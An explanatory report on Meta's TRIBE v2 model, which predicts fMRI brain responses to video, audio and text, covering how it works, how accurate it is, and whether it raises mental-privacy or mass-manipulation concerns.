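# Privacy and manipulation concerns over Meta's TRIBE v2 brain-response model

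## What Meta released, what its AI chief said and why people were alarmed

TRIBE v2 is an artificial intelligence model that predicts how the human brain responds to a video, a sound or a piece of text. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it on 26 March 2026. For a given clip, the model predicts what a brain scanner would record in people exposed to it, in the form of a map of brain activity that changes from moment to moment. The model comes from FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Its name is short for TRImodal Brain Encoder, after the three kinds of input it takes.

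Meta presented the model as a tool for neuroscience and medicine. Critics noted that Meta earns almost all of its money from advertising and runs feeds used by billions of people. In the months after the release, commentators warned that such predictions could expose what goes on in people's minds or help manipulate the public on a large scale. Some of the warnings drew on an interview that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave the technology podcast Core Memory in May 2026.

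### What the scanner records

The model learned from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans. During a scan, a volunteer lies inside a large magnet and watches a film or listens to a story while the scanner takes a picture of the whole brain every second or two. The pictures show changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve cells firing. When a patch of brain tissue works harder, the body sends it more oxygen-rich blood than it uses. Blood carrying oxygen disturbs a magnetic field less than blood that has released it, and the scanner detects the difference. Neuroscientists call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

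The BOLD signal is slow and coarse. It peaks about five seconds after whatever triggered it, so the responses to separate words in a spoken sentence overlap. Each point in the image covers a few cubic millimetres of tissue, which contain hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. Researchers can tell from a rise in the signal that a region became more active, but working out what the person was thinking at that moment is much harder.

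### Encoding and decoding

Much of the argument about TRIBE v2 depends on the direction in which it works. It is an encoding model, which means it predicts the brain activity that a stimulus will cause. To build such a model, researchers scan volunteers watching hours of film, then train the model to reproduce the recordings from the film alone. The trained model can then predict the BOLD signal at each location in the brain for a clip that none of the volunteers saw, without anyone being scanned.

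Decoding goes the other way, starting from a recording of someone's brain activity and working out what that person saw, heard or meant to say. Meta does this research too. Meta AI's 29 June 2026 announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words*, presented Brain2Qwerty, a separate project that turns recorded brain activity into text and is meant to help people communicate without surgery.

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model. *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, Naveen A's column for the Indian newspaper The Goan, summed it up as "stimulus in, predicted blood-oxygen signal out" and added that the model in its present form cannot read mental states from brain activity. Someone who uploads a clip gets a map of how brains tend to respond to it, with no information about the uploader.

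An encoding model can also be used for decoding, though. A researcher who already has a recording of someone's brain activity can run many candidate stimuli through the model and look for the one whose predicted response best fits the recording. This still requires recording that person's brain activity.

### The first model

Meta's researchers built an earlier TRIBE in 2025 for the Algonauts competition, in which teams try to predict the fMRI responses of people watching films. It finished first in a field that Naveen A puts at 263 teams. The model was small by later standards, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a neural network learns in training) and data from low-resolution scans of four people. *Meta's mind-reading movie AI*, an item in the industry newsletter The Rundown AI, reported that those people had watched 80 hours of television and films, and that the model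 predicted activity in 1,000 brain regions.

The worry about manipulation began with this first model, months before TRIBE v2 existed. The Rundown AI wrote that Meta was potentially writing "the instruction manual for neural-level addictive content" and that such systems might make doomscrolling harder to resist. It seems to have based this on the model's good performance in frontal regions of the brain, which it described as controlling attention, decisions and emotional responses. But a model can predict activity in a region involved in attention without anyone knowing which pattern of activity there keeps a viewer watching, and the newsletter cited no experiment in which anyone had used predicted responses to make a video more compelling. The newsletter was guessing about where the research might lead, and it gave the idea two sentences, one in its opening lines and one at the end of the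 item.

Other coverage went further. The description of Limitless' podcast episode *Meta's New AI Can Predict Your Emotions Better Than You* said the model could "even pinpoint your thoughts and fears". One of the hosts said in the episode that it works out what a person is going to think of and how that person will react. This is wrong about the output. The model predicts a blood-oxygen signal, and inferring an emotion from that signal, let alone a particular fear, is a separate and contested step. The episode did spend several minutes on how the technology could go wrong, but listeners who took its title at face value would have worried about a capability the model does not have.

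### The release of TRIBE v2

The second version uses far more data. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the announcement of 26 March, says the researchers used brain recordings from more than 700 healthy volunteers who had been given images, podcasts, videos and text. heise online's *Meta FAIR*, a German news report on the release, gives the total as more than 1,115 hours. It also explains that the team in Paris combined three existing Meta models, one each for video, audio and text, and trained the combination further on the brain recordings.

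According to Meta AI, TRIBE v2 has 70 times the resolution of similar models and can make zero-shot predictions, meaning it needs no further training to make predictions for people, languages and tasks that were absent from its training. Meta released the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), the code, a research paper and a demonstration website that it invited everyone to try. The licence on the weights and code prohibits commercial use. The paper appeared in May on a preprint server, where scientists post work before formal publication.

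According to Meta's announcement, the model is meant to let neuroscientists test ideas about the brain by simulation and to help AI developers build better systems using what it shows about the brain. The simulations are also meant to speed up work on treating neurological disorders.

The first purpose is the most concrete, and one of the tests that Naveen A describes shows how it would work. Neuroscientists have long known that a patch of the brain, the fusiform face area, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. They find it by comparing scans of volunteers looking at faces with scans of them looking at other pictures. Meta's researchers ran experiments of this kind on the model instead of on people, and the predicted activity showed the face area, along with known regions for places, written words and speech. The match was qualitative and inexact, but a laboratory could still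 use such a simulation to try twenty versions of an experiment in an afternoon, then book the scanner for the best one.

The main text of the announcement says that researchers can do without human subjects in some experiments, though its summary describes testing theories "without requiring human subjects", which sounds like a replacement for experiments on people. *The brain in the machine*, an article in IBM's magazine IBM Think, reports that Jean-Rémi King, one of the model's creators, and others said the model's predictions still need experimental testing. King's own hopes are largely medical. He expects doctors to catch neurological disorders earlier, match treatments better to the patient and depend less on expensive imaging machines. His colleague Stéphane d'Ascoli was less specific, saying, "I think we are only starting to scratch the surface of applications."

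Meta AI's announcement calls the model "a digital twin of human neural activity", a phrase that did a good deal to shape the public reaction. Engineers normally use "digital twin" for a software copy of one particular object, such as a single jet engine, which they keep up to date with readings from that object. Meta was using the term more loosely, since TRIBE v2 pools the scans of hundreds of people and its standard output describes how a typical brain responds. A reader who sees the phrase in a headline can easily take it to mean a copy of their own brain. Ninzaverse, a small newsletter, overstated the model's accuracy by telling its subscribers that it predicts "exactly how a human brain will react". The best figure that Naveen A quotes is a correlation of about 0.4 between the predicted and the recorded group response.

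Researchers can, however, make a personal version by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on one person's scans. Naveen A reports that an hour of such scans improves the model's predictions, though the person would first have to spend that hour in a scanner. The word "twin" starts to fit this version, which would begin to hold information about an identifiable person.

### The Core Memory interview

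Alexandr Wang joined Meta in June 2025 from Scale AI, a company he co-founded that prepares training data for AI developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named him the company's first chief AI officer and created a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025). The memo placed FAIR in that division, together with the teams that build Meta's AI products. Wang's views therefore matter to anyone wondering whether a brain-prediction model might move from research into Instagram.

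Ashlee Vance and Kylie Robison, the hosts of Core Memory, published their interview with Wang on 13 May 2026. Later warnings about TRIBE v2 have cited this interview and a remark attributed to Wang about AI that predicts how brains react to media. It is not established what he said on the subject, or whether he said anything about it. The episode's description, Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), mentions Meta's new language model Muse Spark, Wang's quarrel with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Meta's pay packages for researchers and the soup that Zuckerberg delivered to recruits, but it does not mention brain prediction.

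The hosts discussed the interview again nine days later in *Schmidt Out of Luck* (Vance and Robison, 2026), where they remembered Wang as nervous and "a bit reserved on specifics". They talked about Meta's enormous computing power, Wang's dismissal of reports that research-minded and product-minded executives were at odds, and how underwhelming they found the company's AI in daily use. The closest they came to neuroscience was a wristband for Meta's augmented-reality glasses, which detects the nerve signals behind hand movements and turns them into commands. The wristband is a consumer device and is unrelated to TRIBE v2.

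These summaries cannot show that the topic never came up, because they amount to a few paragraphs of description and a few minutes of gossip about an 83-minute interview. They also give no reliable record of Wang's words, so there are no grounds for stating that he named TRIBE v2 or linked brain prediction to a product. The case against the model has to rest on what it can do and who might want to use it.

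### The reactions to TRIBE v2

The clearest version of the manipulation worry came from a blog. Hollow Labs' *TRIBE v2* accepts that Meta's scientific aims are "real and legitimate" but describes another possible use of the release. If a model can predict how a brain responds to a piece of content, a publisher could in theory upload a video, look at the predicted response, change the video and test it again before putting it out. Each round would take a scanner and weeks of work with human volunteers, but with the model it takes very little time and involves no one but the publisher.

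People had begun to try this within about two weeks of the release. In *Meta Built a Brain Simulator*, a one-minute video of 10 April, Ethan (2026) says he runs every clip through TRIBE v2 and rewrites the passages where predicted brain activity is low. He assumes that low predicted activity makes viewers scroll away, but gives no figures to support this.

Naveen A's column, published on the same day as the Wang interview, is calmer in tone and more worried about what comes next than about the model itself. Naveen A doesn't expect anyone to scan people in secret, because an fMRI scanner costs millions of dollars and fills a room, but fears that progress on models like this one will speed up the decoding of signals from lighter equipment. The column's examples are electroencephalography (EEG), which reads electrical activity through sensors on the scalp; functional near-infrared spectroscopy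 (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull; and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field. Companies already sell some equipment of this sort to consumers, under rules that Naveen A describes as a grey zone. The worry is reasonable for EEG and fNIRS, which fit into a headset or a cap, but weaker for MEG, since most MEG systems still need a magnetically shielded room.

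The column is ambivalent about the open release. If Meta had kept the weights private, control over the technology would have stayed with three or four laboratories. Publishing them spreads that control, but it also spreads any decoding tools that later researchers build on them, which raises the question of who is responsible for those adaptations. Naveen A proposes that companies disclose the training data behind any brain-encoding model they deploy clinically or commercially, that anyone who fine-tunes a model on identifiable brain data face access controls and audits, and that regulators clearly distinguish encoding research from the deployment of decoding. These proposals mainly address data taken from people's brains, so they would do little about Ethan's editing routine, which uses no brain data beyond the recordings the model was trained on.

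The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), a news report of 11 November, describes neuroscientists as divided over a different question, whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it. Several teams, including Meta's, are betting tens of millions of dollars that neural networks trained on ever more brain data will keep improving, much as language models did. Two researchers, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, debated in The Journal of Neuroscience whether success at prediction would lead to understanding. Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, had already said of such models to IBM Think, "By construction, they cannot advance our understanding of the brain." Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania told the same magazine that people keep confusing the ability to predict with understanding.

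Friston's scepticism does not remove the concern about manipulation, even if he is entirely right about the science. An advertiser does not need to know why a scene produces a certain response. A reliable prediction is enough, provided that the response has some bearing on what viewers then do.

### Two separate claims

Most of the public alarm runs together two claims that need different evidence.

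The privacy claim is that a model like this lets its user learn things about a person's mind that the person has not disclosed. For this to be true of TRIBE v2, a prediction would have to be about a particular person and contain something the user could not have known from the clip alone. The standard output is a typical response to a given clip, which seems to meet neither condition. A version fine-tuned on one person's scans is more likely to meet both, as is a future system that works from a headset. Both would require measuring the person's brain first, so the person would have had a chance to refuse.

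The manipulation claim is that anyone who can easily predict brain responses can adjust content until it produces the response they want, and so influence large numbers of people without giving them reasons. This requires no information about any individual, but predicted brain activity would have to indicate something a manipulator cares about, such as whether people keep watching, buy the product or change their vote. Adjusting content to fit the prediction would also have to work better than what platforms can already do, which is to show two versions of a post to real users and count the clicks. To count as manipulation, the influence would have to work by concealment or by exploiting a weakness. Changing viewers' brain responses is not enough, since an editor also does that by cutting a dull scene.

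TRIBE v2 ordinarily predicts an average brain response. That should reassure people who fear having their own thoughts exposed, but it does not ease concerns about mass persuasion, because someone who wants to sway ten million viewers is interested in the average.

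## How TRIBE v2 predicts a brain response, and how accurately

TRIBE v2 converts the output of Meta's existing video, audio and text models into a predicted BOLD signal. It contains no theory of how the brain works. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), the paper that accompanies the model, describes the design. "In silico" means on a computer instead of in a living subject.

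### From a film clip to a brain map

A 100-second film scene might show a woman turning round at 40 seconds and saying "You're late". The software splits the scene into video, audio and a timed transcript, and passes each to a different pretrained model. V-JEPA 2 processes the video, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 the audio and Llama 3.2 the transcript. The researchers froze all three models, leaving their weights unchanged while training the rest of the system.

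For every half-second of the scene, the three models produce features, which are long lists of numbers describing the scene. The video features for the moment when the woman speaks summarise 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. The text features depend on the 1,024 words before hers, so "late" gets different numbers in a wedding comedy and in a spy film. The audio features come from minute-long stretches of sound and reflect what comes after a moment as well as before it, although a real listener would not have heard the later sound yet. The system then shrinks each model's list to 384 numbers and joins the three into one list of 1,152.

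A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes all 100 seconds together, combining information from every half-second, so a face early in the scene can affect the prediction for a line spoken much later. The system then reduces the result to one list per second. A final layer turns each list into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and at 8,802 points in deeper regions such as the amygdala and the hippocampus.

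The BOLD signal is delayed by five seconds, so the researchers paired the scan from second 45 with the scene at second 40, when the woman speaks. This correction is approximate. When Strawa (2026) played pure tones to the model in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, the predicted responses peaked two to three seconds later than the correction allows for. Ethan, who uses these predictions to edit his clips, could therefore cut the wrong line.

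During training, the researchers also blanked out each of the three inputs at random, 30% of the time, so that the model could handle a silent film or a podcast. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, the documentation of a toolkit that packages such models for neuroscientists, explains that the software first converts a text file into synthetic speech. The model therefore predicts the response of someone hearing a written post read aloud.

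Extracting the features took 128 graphics processors 24 hours, and training the rest of the model took less than a day on one processor. An individual can afford to run the finished model. Strawa paid for a whole audit himself, using about eight hours on a single high-end processor.

### A layer for each person and a layer for everyone

Two people watching the same scene produce different scans because their brains differ in shape and in the exact position of each functional area, and their minds wander at different moments. The final layer therefore has a separate set of weights for each volunteer in the training data. For the cortex alone, that is 1,152 times 20,484, or about 23.6 million weights per person.

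Those weights can't be used for someone who wasn't in the training data, so the researchers added an "unseen subject" layer. In about a tenth of cases during training, the system used this shared layer instead of the volunteer's own, so it had to fit everyone's recordings without information about whose they were. Training penalised the square of each error, and the single prediction that minimises the total squared error is the mean. If three viewers' signals at some point in the brain are 1, 2 and 6, the best shared prediction is 3, which matches none of them. The same applies at every point on the cortex, so the layer learns to predict a group-averaged response.

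The public version has only the shared layer. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, examined the released weights and found no parameters for any individual. When they requested predictions for four people from the training data, the outputs were bit-for-bit identical. The released model also predicts responses only in the cortex, leaving out the deeper regions that the TRIBE v2 paper describes.

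### Who was in the data

TRIBE v2's main training used 451.6 hours of scans from 25 people. The whole collection contains 1,117.7 hours from 720 people, and the other 695 people served to test the result. News reports often say the model learned from more than 700 people, which counts the test group as training data. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* gives the training data as more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 subjects. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, a follow-up paper by Meta's own researchers (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026), does the same.

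| Recordings | What the volunteers did | People | Hours of scans | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Watched *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | Training |
| BoldMoments | Watched three-second clips | 10 | 61.9 | Training |
| Lebel2023 | Listened to podcast stories | 8 | 85.8 | Training |
| Wen2017 | Watched silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | Training |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Watched one of ten films | 86 | 160.6 | Testing |
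| Le Petit Prince | Listened to speech | 112 | 180.2 | Testing |
| Narratives | Listened to stories | 321 | 146.6 | Testing |
| Human Connectome Project | Watched film | 176 | 178.7 | Testing |

(For the Human Connectome Project the paper elsewhere gives 167 people, which would bring the total down to 711.)

Four people supplied almost 60% of the training hours. The researchers trained on a few people with many hours each because earlier work had found that this gives better models, and they kept the large groups for testing because a reliable average needs many brains. This split makes the test results more impressive, since the model had to predict the responses of hundreds of people whose scans had played no part in its training. It also means that the "typical" brain in TRIBE v2 comes from 25 people, and mostly from four of them.

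Meta AI advertised a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. The figure presumably comes from the voxel counts (voxels are the small cubes that make up a scan), which The Decoder reported as 70,000 for TRIBE v2 and 1,000 for the first TRIBE. In the paper, TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 below it, or 29,286 in all. The first TRIBE predicted average activity in 1,000 regions, so the increase is about 29-fold, or 20-fold for the cortex alone.

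The detail in a prediction is limited because the final layer computes the entire map for a given second from 1,152 numbers. Every map it can produce is therefore a blend of at most 1,152 fixed patterns. The points on the cortex are also about 4 millimetres apart, according to Strawa.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

D'Ascoli and colleagues scored the model by correlating its predicted signals with the recorded ones over time in each part of the brain. Their main result comes from the Human Connectome Project, whose volunteers watched film in a 7-tesla scanner, a more powerful machine than the 3-tesla ones used for the other recordings. With no further training, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation (R) of close to 0.4 with the group-averaged response. The median volunteer's own scan had a correlation with the group about half as high.

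Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two signals have in common, so a correlation of 0.4 means the prediction accounts for roughly 16% of the rises and falls in the group's signal. This is still a strong result for fMRI.

Software can match the group better than a scan of one of its members can because individual scans are noisy. The Decoder's report mentions heartbeat, head movement and interference from the equipment, and whatever a viewer is thinking about adds more variation. Researchers normally remove all this by averaging many scans.

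Averaging many scans removes most of the variation that viewers don't share. Suppose each viewer's signal consists of a response that all viewers share plus a remainder unrelated to anyone else's. If one scan correlates with the group at 0.2, the shared response makes up only about 4% of the variation in that scan. Averaging 176 scans keeps the shared response and cuts the variance of the remainder to 1/176, so the shared response makes up about 88% of the variation in the average. A prediction contains no noise from heartbeats or head movement, so it can get most of the shared response wrong and still correlate better with the group average than a single scan does.

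On the same assumptions, averaging the scans of about five viewers would match the group as well as TRIBE v2 does. Most of the unexplained 84% must then be a real response that the model misses, because the group average contains so little noise. These figures are rough, since they apply one correlation to the whole cortex and accuracy varies widely between areas. TRIBE v2 estimates the group's response better than one viewer's noisy scan does, but the comparison gives no evidence that it can tell what is in that viewer's scan.

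Predicting individuals is harder, as the 2025 Algonauts competition showed. The first TRIBE won with a mean correlation of 0.2146 between its predictions and the recordings of four people, ranging from 0.1720 for the least predictable person to 0.2381 for the most. Other teams were close behind, with the runner-up scoring 0.2096 and the fifth-placed team 0.2055. For one of the four people, two rival teams did better than Meta's.

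Part of the model's accuracy comes from combining sight, sound and language. *TRIBE* (2025), the paper on the first model, found that models given only one kind of input did well in the matching part of the brain, such as the visual cortex for video, but fell behind in areas that combine the senses. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same with the new version. Using all three inputs raised the score by up to 50% over the best single input in the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet.

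They also compared TRIBE v2 with a simpler linear model that received the same features, which made the test fair. TRIBE v2 scored higher on every dataset. The researchers removed slow drifts from the recordings after noticing that a model could use them to score higher in areas it otherwise predicted poorly. This correction lowered their results considerably.

### Personal versions, deeper regions and more data

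Fine-tuning the model on one person's recordings recovers some of the individual differences that averaging removes. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights in a single pass through half of each test volunteer's recordings, up to one hour, then tested the personal version on recordings not used in training. It predicted that person's responses better than the general model did in every dataset, and it scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. The personal version therefore contains information specific to one person, which is why it raises a privacy concern.

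The model's correlations were two to three times lower in regions below the cortex, although still above chance in most of them. Researchers have used recorded activity in one of these regions, the nucleus accumbens, to forecast people's choices. Doing the same with predicted activity would mean relying on a region that the paper's model predicts poorly and the public model does not cover.

Accuracy kept rising as the researchers trained the model on more hours of scans per person from Courtois NeuroMod, and it had not levelled off when they ran out of data. The rise was log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data added about the same amount. Going from 40 to 80 hours per person would help about as much as going from 20 to 40 did, but would take twice as many extra hours of scanning. The researchers tested only the effect of more hours from the same four volunteers, so the result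 doesn't establish whether scanning thousands of people for an hour each would help as much.

### Classic experiments on a simulated brain

Laboratory experiments are less like the model's training material than films and podcasts are. The researchers took several tests, including the simulated search for the face area, from the Individual Brain Charting project, which had put volunteers through a long series of standard experiments. They showed the model each picture for one second in every eight. The predictions located the areas for faces, places and written words, as well as one that responds to bodies. The predicted maps correlated significantly with the real ones across 360 regions of the cortex.

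The researchers had to adapt the language experiments more. The original sentences were in French, so they translated them into English and had a synthetic voice read them out. They could not download the film originally used to compare speech with other sounds, so they used scenes from the Algonauts data instead. This made the test easier, because the model had trained on recordings from the same source. The model predicted more activity on the left side of the brain for full sentences than for lists of unconnected words, as happens in people. It also predicted more activity for complicated sentences than for simple ones in Broca's area, which has long been associated with grammar.

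One experiment compared sentences about emotional pain with sentences about physical pain. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted that brain responses to them would differ in the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus. The model had to distinguish two kinds of sentence, not detect what kind of pain someone was in. Llama's features already contain a good deal of information about what a sentence means, so the achievement was predicting where in the brain the responses would differ.

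### How the model fares in other tests

Strawa tested whether TRIBE v2 reproduces two of the best-established maps in the brain. In the visual cortex, neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and whatever appears on the left activates the right side of the brain. Preferred pitch changes gradually across the auditory cortex. Strawa gave TRIBE v2 the flickering checkerboards and rising and falling tones that neuroscientists use to draw these maps, after first checking that the method could find the known maps in an artificial model.

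TRIBE v2's predictions contained neither map. The left-right difference in the primary visual cortex had an effect size of 0.05, compared with 2.73 in the artificial model. Preferred pitches in the auditory cortex spanned 0.14 octaves instead of 2. For moving dots, however, 22% of the most motion-selective points (the top 1% of the cortex) fell inside the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex.

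The visual failure probably comes from the model's design. To keep the data manageable, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the video features over the whole picture, which they warned would discard information about position. The model therefore receives a good description of what is on screen and how it moves, but almost nothing about where it is. It is unlikely to show an advertiser how the visual cortex responds when a product moves from the left of the frame to the right. Strawa could not explain the missing pitch map, since the audio features are not averaged in the same way. That test was also limited because the primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points at this resolution.

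When Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the test videos, a change no viewer could notice, the share of motion-selective points in the right place fell from 22% to 10.7%. Stanislaw Wozniak of IBM Research had told IBM Think that AI models are usually much less robust than brains in unforeseen circumstances.

Still images are another unfamiliar case, because TRIBE v2 trained on moving video and has to process a picture as a video without motion. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, fed it charts from a 2018 experiment in which Walden and colleagues scanned 20 people reading bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. The model predicted which type of chart would produce the stronger response in each of 14 areas of the cortex, and it matched the human result in 11, compared with about seven expected from guessing.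 This test is lenient because it ignores the size of the difference, and some of the correct answers in frontal areas rested on differences close to zero.

In a more demanding test, Benchetrit and colleagues used TRIBE v2 to generate artificial scans for thousands of photographs. They trained decoders on these scans to test whether the decoders could identify, from a real person's scan, which photograph that person had seen. Adding artificial scans to real ones helped a great deal when real data were scarce. On one dataset, decoders reached full performance with about 4 hours of a person's scans instead of 13.3. When trained on artificial scans alone, the main decoders performed slightly above chance on that dataset and at chance on the other. The predictions contain some information about particular images, but far too little to replace recordings of the person.

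TRIBE v2 computes its predictions entirely from the features of its three input models, so the brain-prediction step cannot add information about a clip that is missing from those features. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested whether predicted brain responses were better than video features alone for estimating how well people remember short videos. On one collection of 820 clips, the predicted responses did better, with a rank correlation of 0.415 against 0.368. On another, of 499 clips, they did worse, at 0.544 against 0.594. Rodrigues had expected them to do better on the second collection, which was the source of some of TRIBE v2's training clips. The brain-prediction step rearranges the information in a way that sometimes helps, but there is no obvious way to know in advance when it will.

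### The limits its makers acknowledge

d'Ascoli and colleagues are open about what the model leaves out. The BOLD signal cannot follow nerve cells that fire within milliseconds. The inputs cover sight, sound and language, with no touch, smell or sense of balance. The volunteers were healthy, and the researchers say that the model does not yet cover how brains develop or how illness changes them. That makes the medical uses in Meta's announcement a hope for later versions.

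They regard another limit as more fundamental. TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and cannot represent a person who is trying to do something. The chart experiment suggests how this affects its predictions. Walden's volunteers had to answer questions about what they saw, while the model received only the charts, and the differences it predicted in the frontal areas were among its smallest. Nasirzadeh Orang and While think the missing task may be part of the reason, though it does not readily explain an error in a parietal area where the model picked the wrong type of chart. People scrolling through a feed also have a task, since they keep deciding whether to stay or move on, whereas the volunteers whose scans trained the model lay still and took in whatever came next.

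## Whether a predicted brain response reveals anything private

Mental privacy is a person's control over what others can learn about their thoughts, feelings and perceptions. Nobody has complete control, since faces and shopping habits reveal a good deal. The term is used mostly in debates about devices that measure the brain, because these might detect things a person has neither said nor shown. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the "neurorights" that researchers proposed in 2017, along with mental integrity and the freedom to direct one's own mental life.

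Whether a brain response predicted by TRIBE v2 reveals anything private about a person depends on whether they are a volunteer whose scans Meta used, someone who has never had a brain scan, or someone who has agreed to a personal version of the model.

### What the volunteers agreed to

The 720 people in TRIBE v2's data took part in studies by other research groups, which published their brain recordings for other scientists to use. The participants did not sign up for TRIBE v2, and Meta's researchers did not scan anyone for it.

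Sharing scans saves money. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 913 publications based on one sharing initiative's data and estimated that collecting those data afresh would cost between $0.89 billion and $1.71 billion. Another benefit they cite is that old scans can answer questions the original investigators never thought of. Volunteers who consent to sharing are therefore agreeing to research that nobody can yet describe.

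Whether Meta's reuse fits that agreement depends on the wording of the consent forms and data licences for eight separate collections. A form that lets any researcher use the anonymised scans for any scientific purpose would cover FAIR, which built and published a research model, but a form that mentions only university or medical research might not. Even under a broad form, a volunteer who was scanned to help stroke patients may object to having helped an advertising company. That objection is about the purpose of the research, so it applies even if nobody learns anything about the volunteer.

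Changing one's mind is difficult after publication, because anyone may have copied the recordings. A trained model adds another obstacle. Each of the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers supplied about 67 hours of scans, roughly 15% of everything TRIBE v2 trained on, and the surest way for Meta to remove one of them would be to train the model again without those hours. (Courtois NeuroMod scanned six people in all, but d'Ascoli and colleagues could use only four because the other two people's recordings were not public.)

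Meta is now paying for new recordings, which gives researchers a chance to ask for consent more directly. *The Digital Brain Project* (2026), a press release from Rothschild Hospital Foundation, the Paris hospital that coordinates the work, announces a budget of $15 million and grants of up to $500,000 for each of nine academic teams. Volunteers will play games, solve problems and make decisions in high-precision scanners. The project will publish the whole anonymised dataset and the models built from it. Its teams can tell volunteers at the outset that Meta funds the work and that the scans will train models of the brain, but not who will download the data in ten years' time. Recordings of people making decisions may also reveal more about them than recordings of people watching *Friends*.

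### Whether anyone can put a name to a scan

Researchers remove names before they publish scans. *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories* describes other usual precautions, such as blurring or cutting away the face in structural images (detailed pictures of the head's anatomy) and password-protecting files. It also warns that newer software can undo some of this protection.

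One reason for concern is a technique called brain fingerprinting. Researchers scan people at rest, divide each brain into regions and calculate how closely the activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together. These correlations make up a person's connectivity profile. The researchers then scan the same people again and try to match each new profile to an old one. In 2015 this worked for up to 95% of 126 people, according to *Spine-prints*, a later study that applies the idea to the spinal cord.

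The match requires only a small part of the profile. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, used about 3,300 scans from the Human Connectome Project, one of the collections Meta also used to test TRIBE v2. They could tell individuals apart with as few as 40 of 64,620 connections. No particular connections were essential, and even small random samples worked. Deleting the most distinctive part of each scan therefore wouldn't prevent identification.

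*Brainprints*, a study of MEG recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic field, starts with two datasets that contain some of the same people. A successful match shows that an anonymous person in one dataset also appears anonymously in the other. To identify that person, someone would need a named scan or personal details attached to one of the records.

Pernet and colleagues build their assessment on this distinction. They asked brain-imaging specialists to rate 34 types of data from 1 to 5, once for how likely the data are to lead to a person's identity (re-identification) and once for how well they distinguish one person from another (singling out). These are some of the ratings they settled on:

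| Type of data | Re-identification | Singling out | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw structural scan of the head | 4 | 5 | Identifiable |
| Structural scan with the face removed | 2 | 4 | Distinctive |
| fMRI connectivity profile | 2 | 4 | Distinctive |
| Raw fMRI recording | 2 | 3 | Distinctive |
| Preprocessed fMRI recording | 1 | 3 | Distinctive |
| Map of activity during a task | 1 | 2 | Low likelihood |

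Raw structural scans were the only type in the "identifiable" class, because software can reconstruct a face from them and compare it with photographs. Pernet and colleagues cite an experiment by Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) on 182 people, in which every scan had a matching photograph in the set. Commercial face recognition picked the right photograph 92% to 98% of the time, and free software did so up to 59% of the time.

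Identifying someone from a brain scan is much harder when the face has been removed and there are more possible matches. Jwa and colleagues (2024), whose figures Pernet and colleagues also report, found accuracy of 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The last figure is still about 260 times better than guessing, but it means that 9,997 out of 10,000 identifications would be wrong.

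These ratings come from people who openly want their colleagues to keep sharing scans. They complain that researchers who write "identification" when they mean uniqueness produce striking titles but do lasting harm to data sharing. The ratings leave out people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain. They also leave out the age, sex and medical details that usually accompany a scan and can identify someone more easily than the scan itself. The low risk also depends on there being few public brain scans with names attached, which a leak from a large hospital would change.

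TRIBE v2 adds little to the danger. The recordings were available before Meta used them, and the released model has no settings for any individual. Its prediction for an episode of *Friends* might largely reflect the responses of the four people who watched the series in the scanner, but it would blend those responses and would not include anyone's name.

### Users with no scan

The standard model's only input is the clip, so its prediction alone reveals nothing about any particular viewer. If Ana and Ben play the same video, the model predicts the same response for both, even if Ana cries and Ben falls asleep.

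But platforms also record who watched each clip, for how long and what they did next, and someone could combine those records with the predictions. Suppose a platform ran 200 clips from Ana's feed through TRIBE v2, averaged the predicted responses to the clips she finished, and subtracted the average for those she skipped. The result might show that she tends to finish videos predicted to produce strong responses in brain areas that process faces and speech. That would be information about Ana in particular, obtained without her disclosing it or anyone scanning her brain. So the fact that TRIBE v2 predicts a group average does not by itself rule out using it to profile individuals.

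It is less clear that the brain predictions would add anything. The platform would have calculated Ana's profile entirely from the clips and her viewing record, both of which it already had. Information theory has a rule for this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be something private about Ana, H her viewing record together with the clips, and f(H) the brain responses that the model predicts from them. Then

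I(X; f(H)) ≤ I(X; H),

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Processing the record can't create information about Ana that was not already in it.

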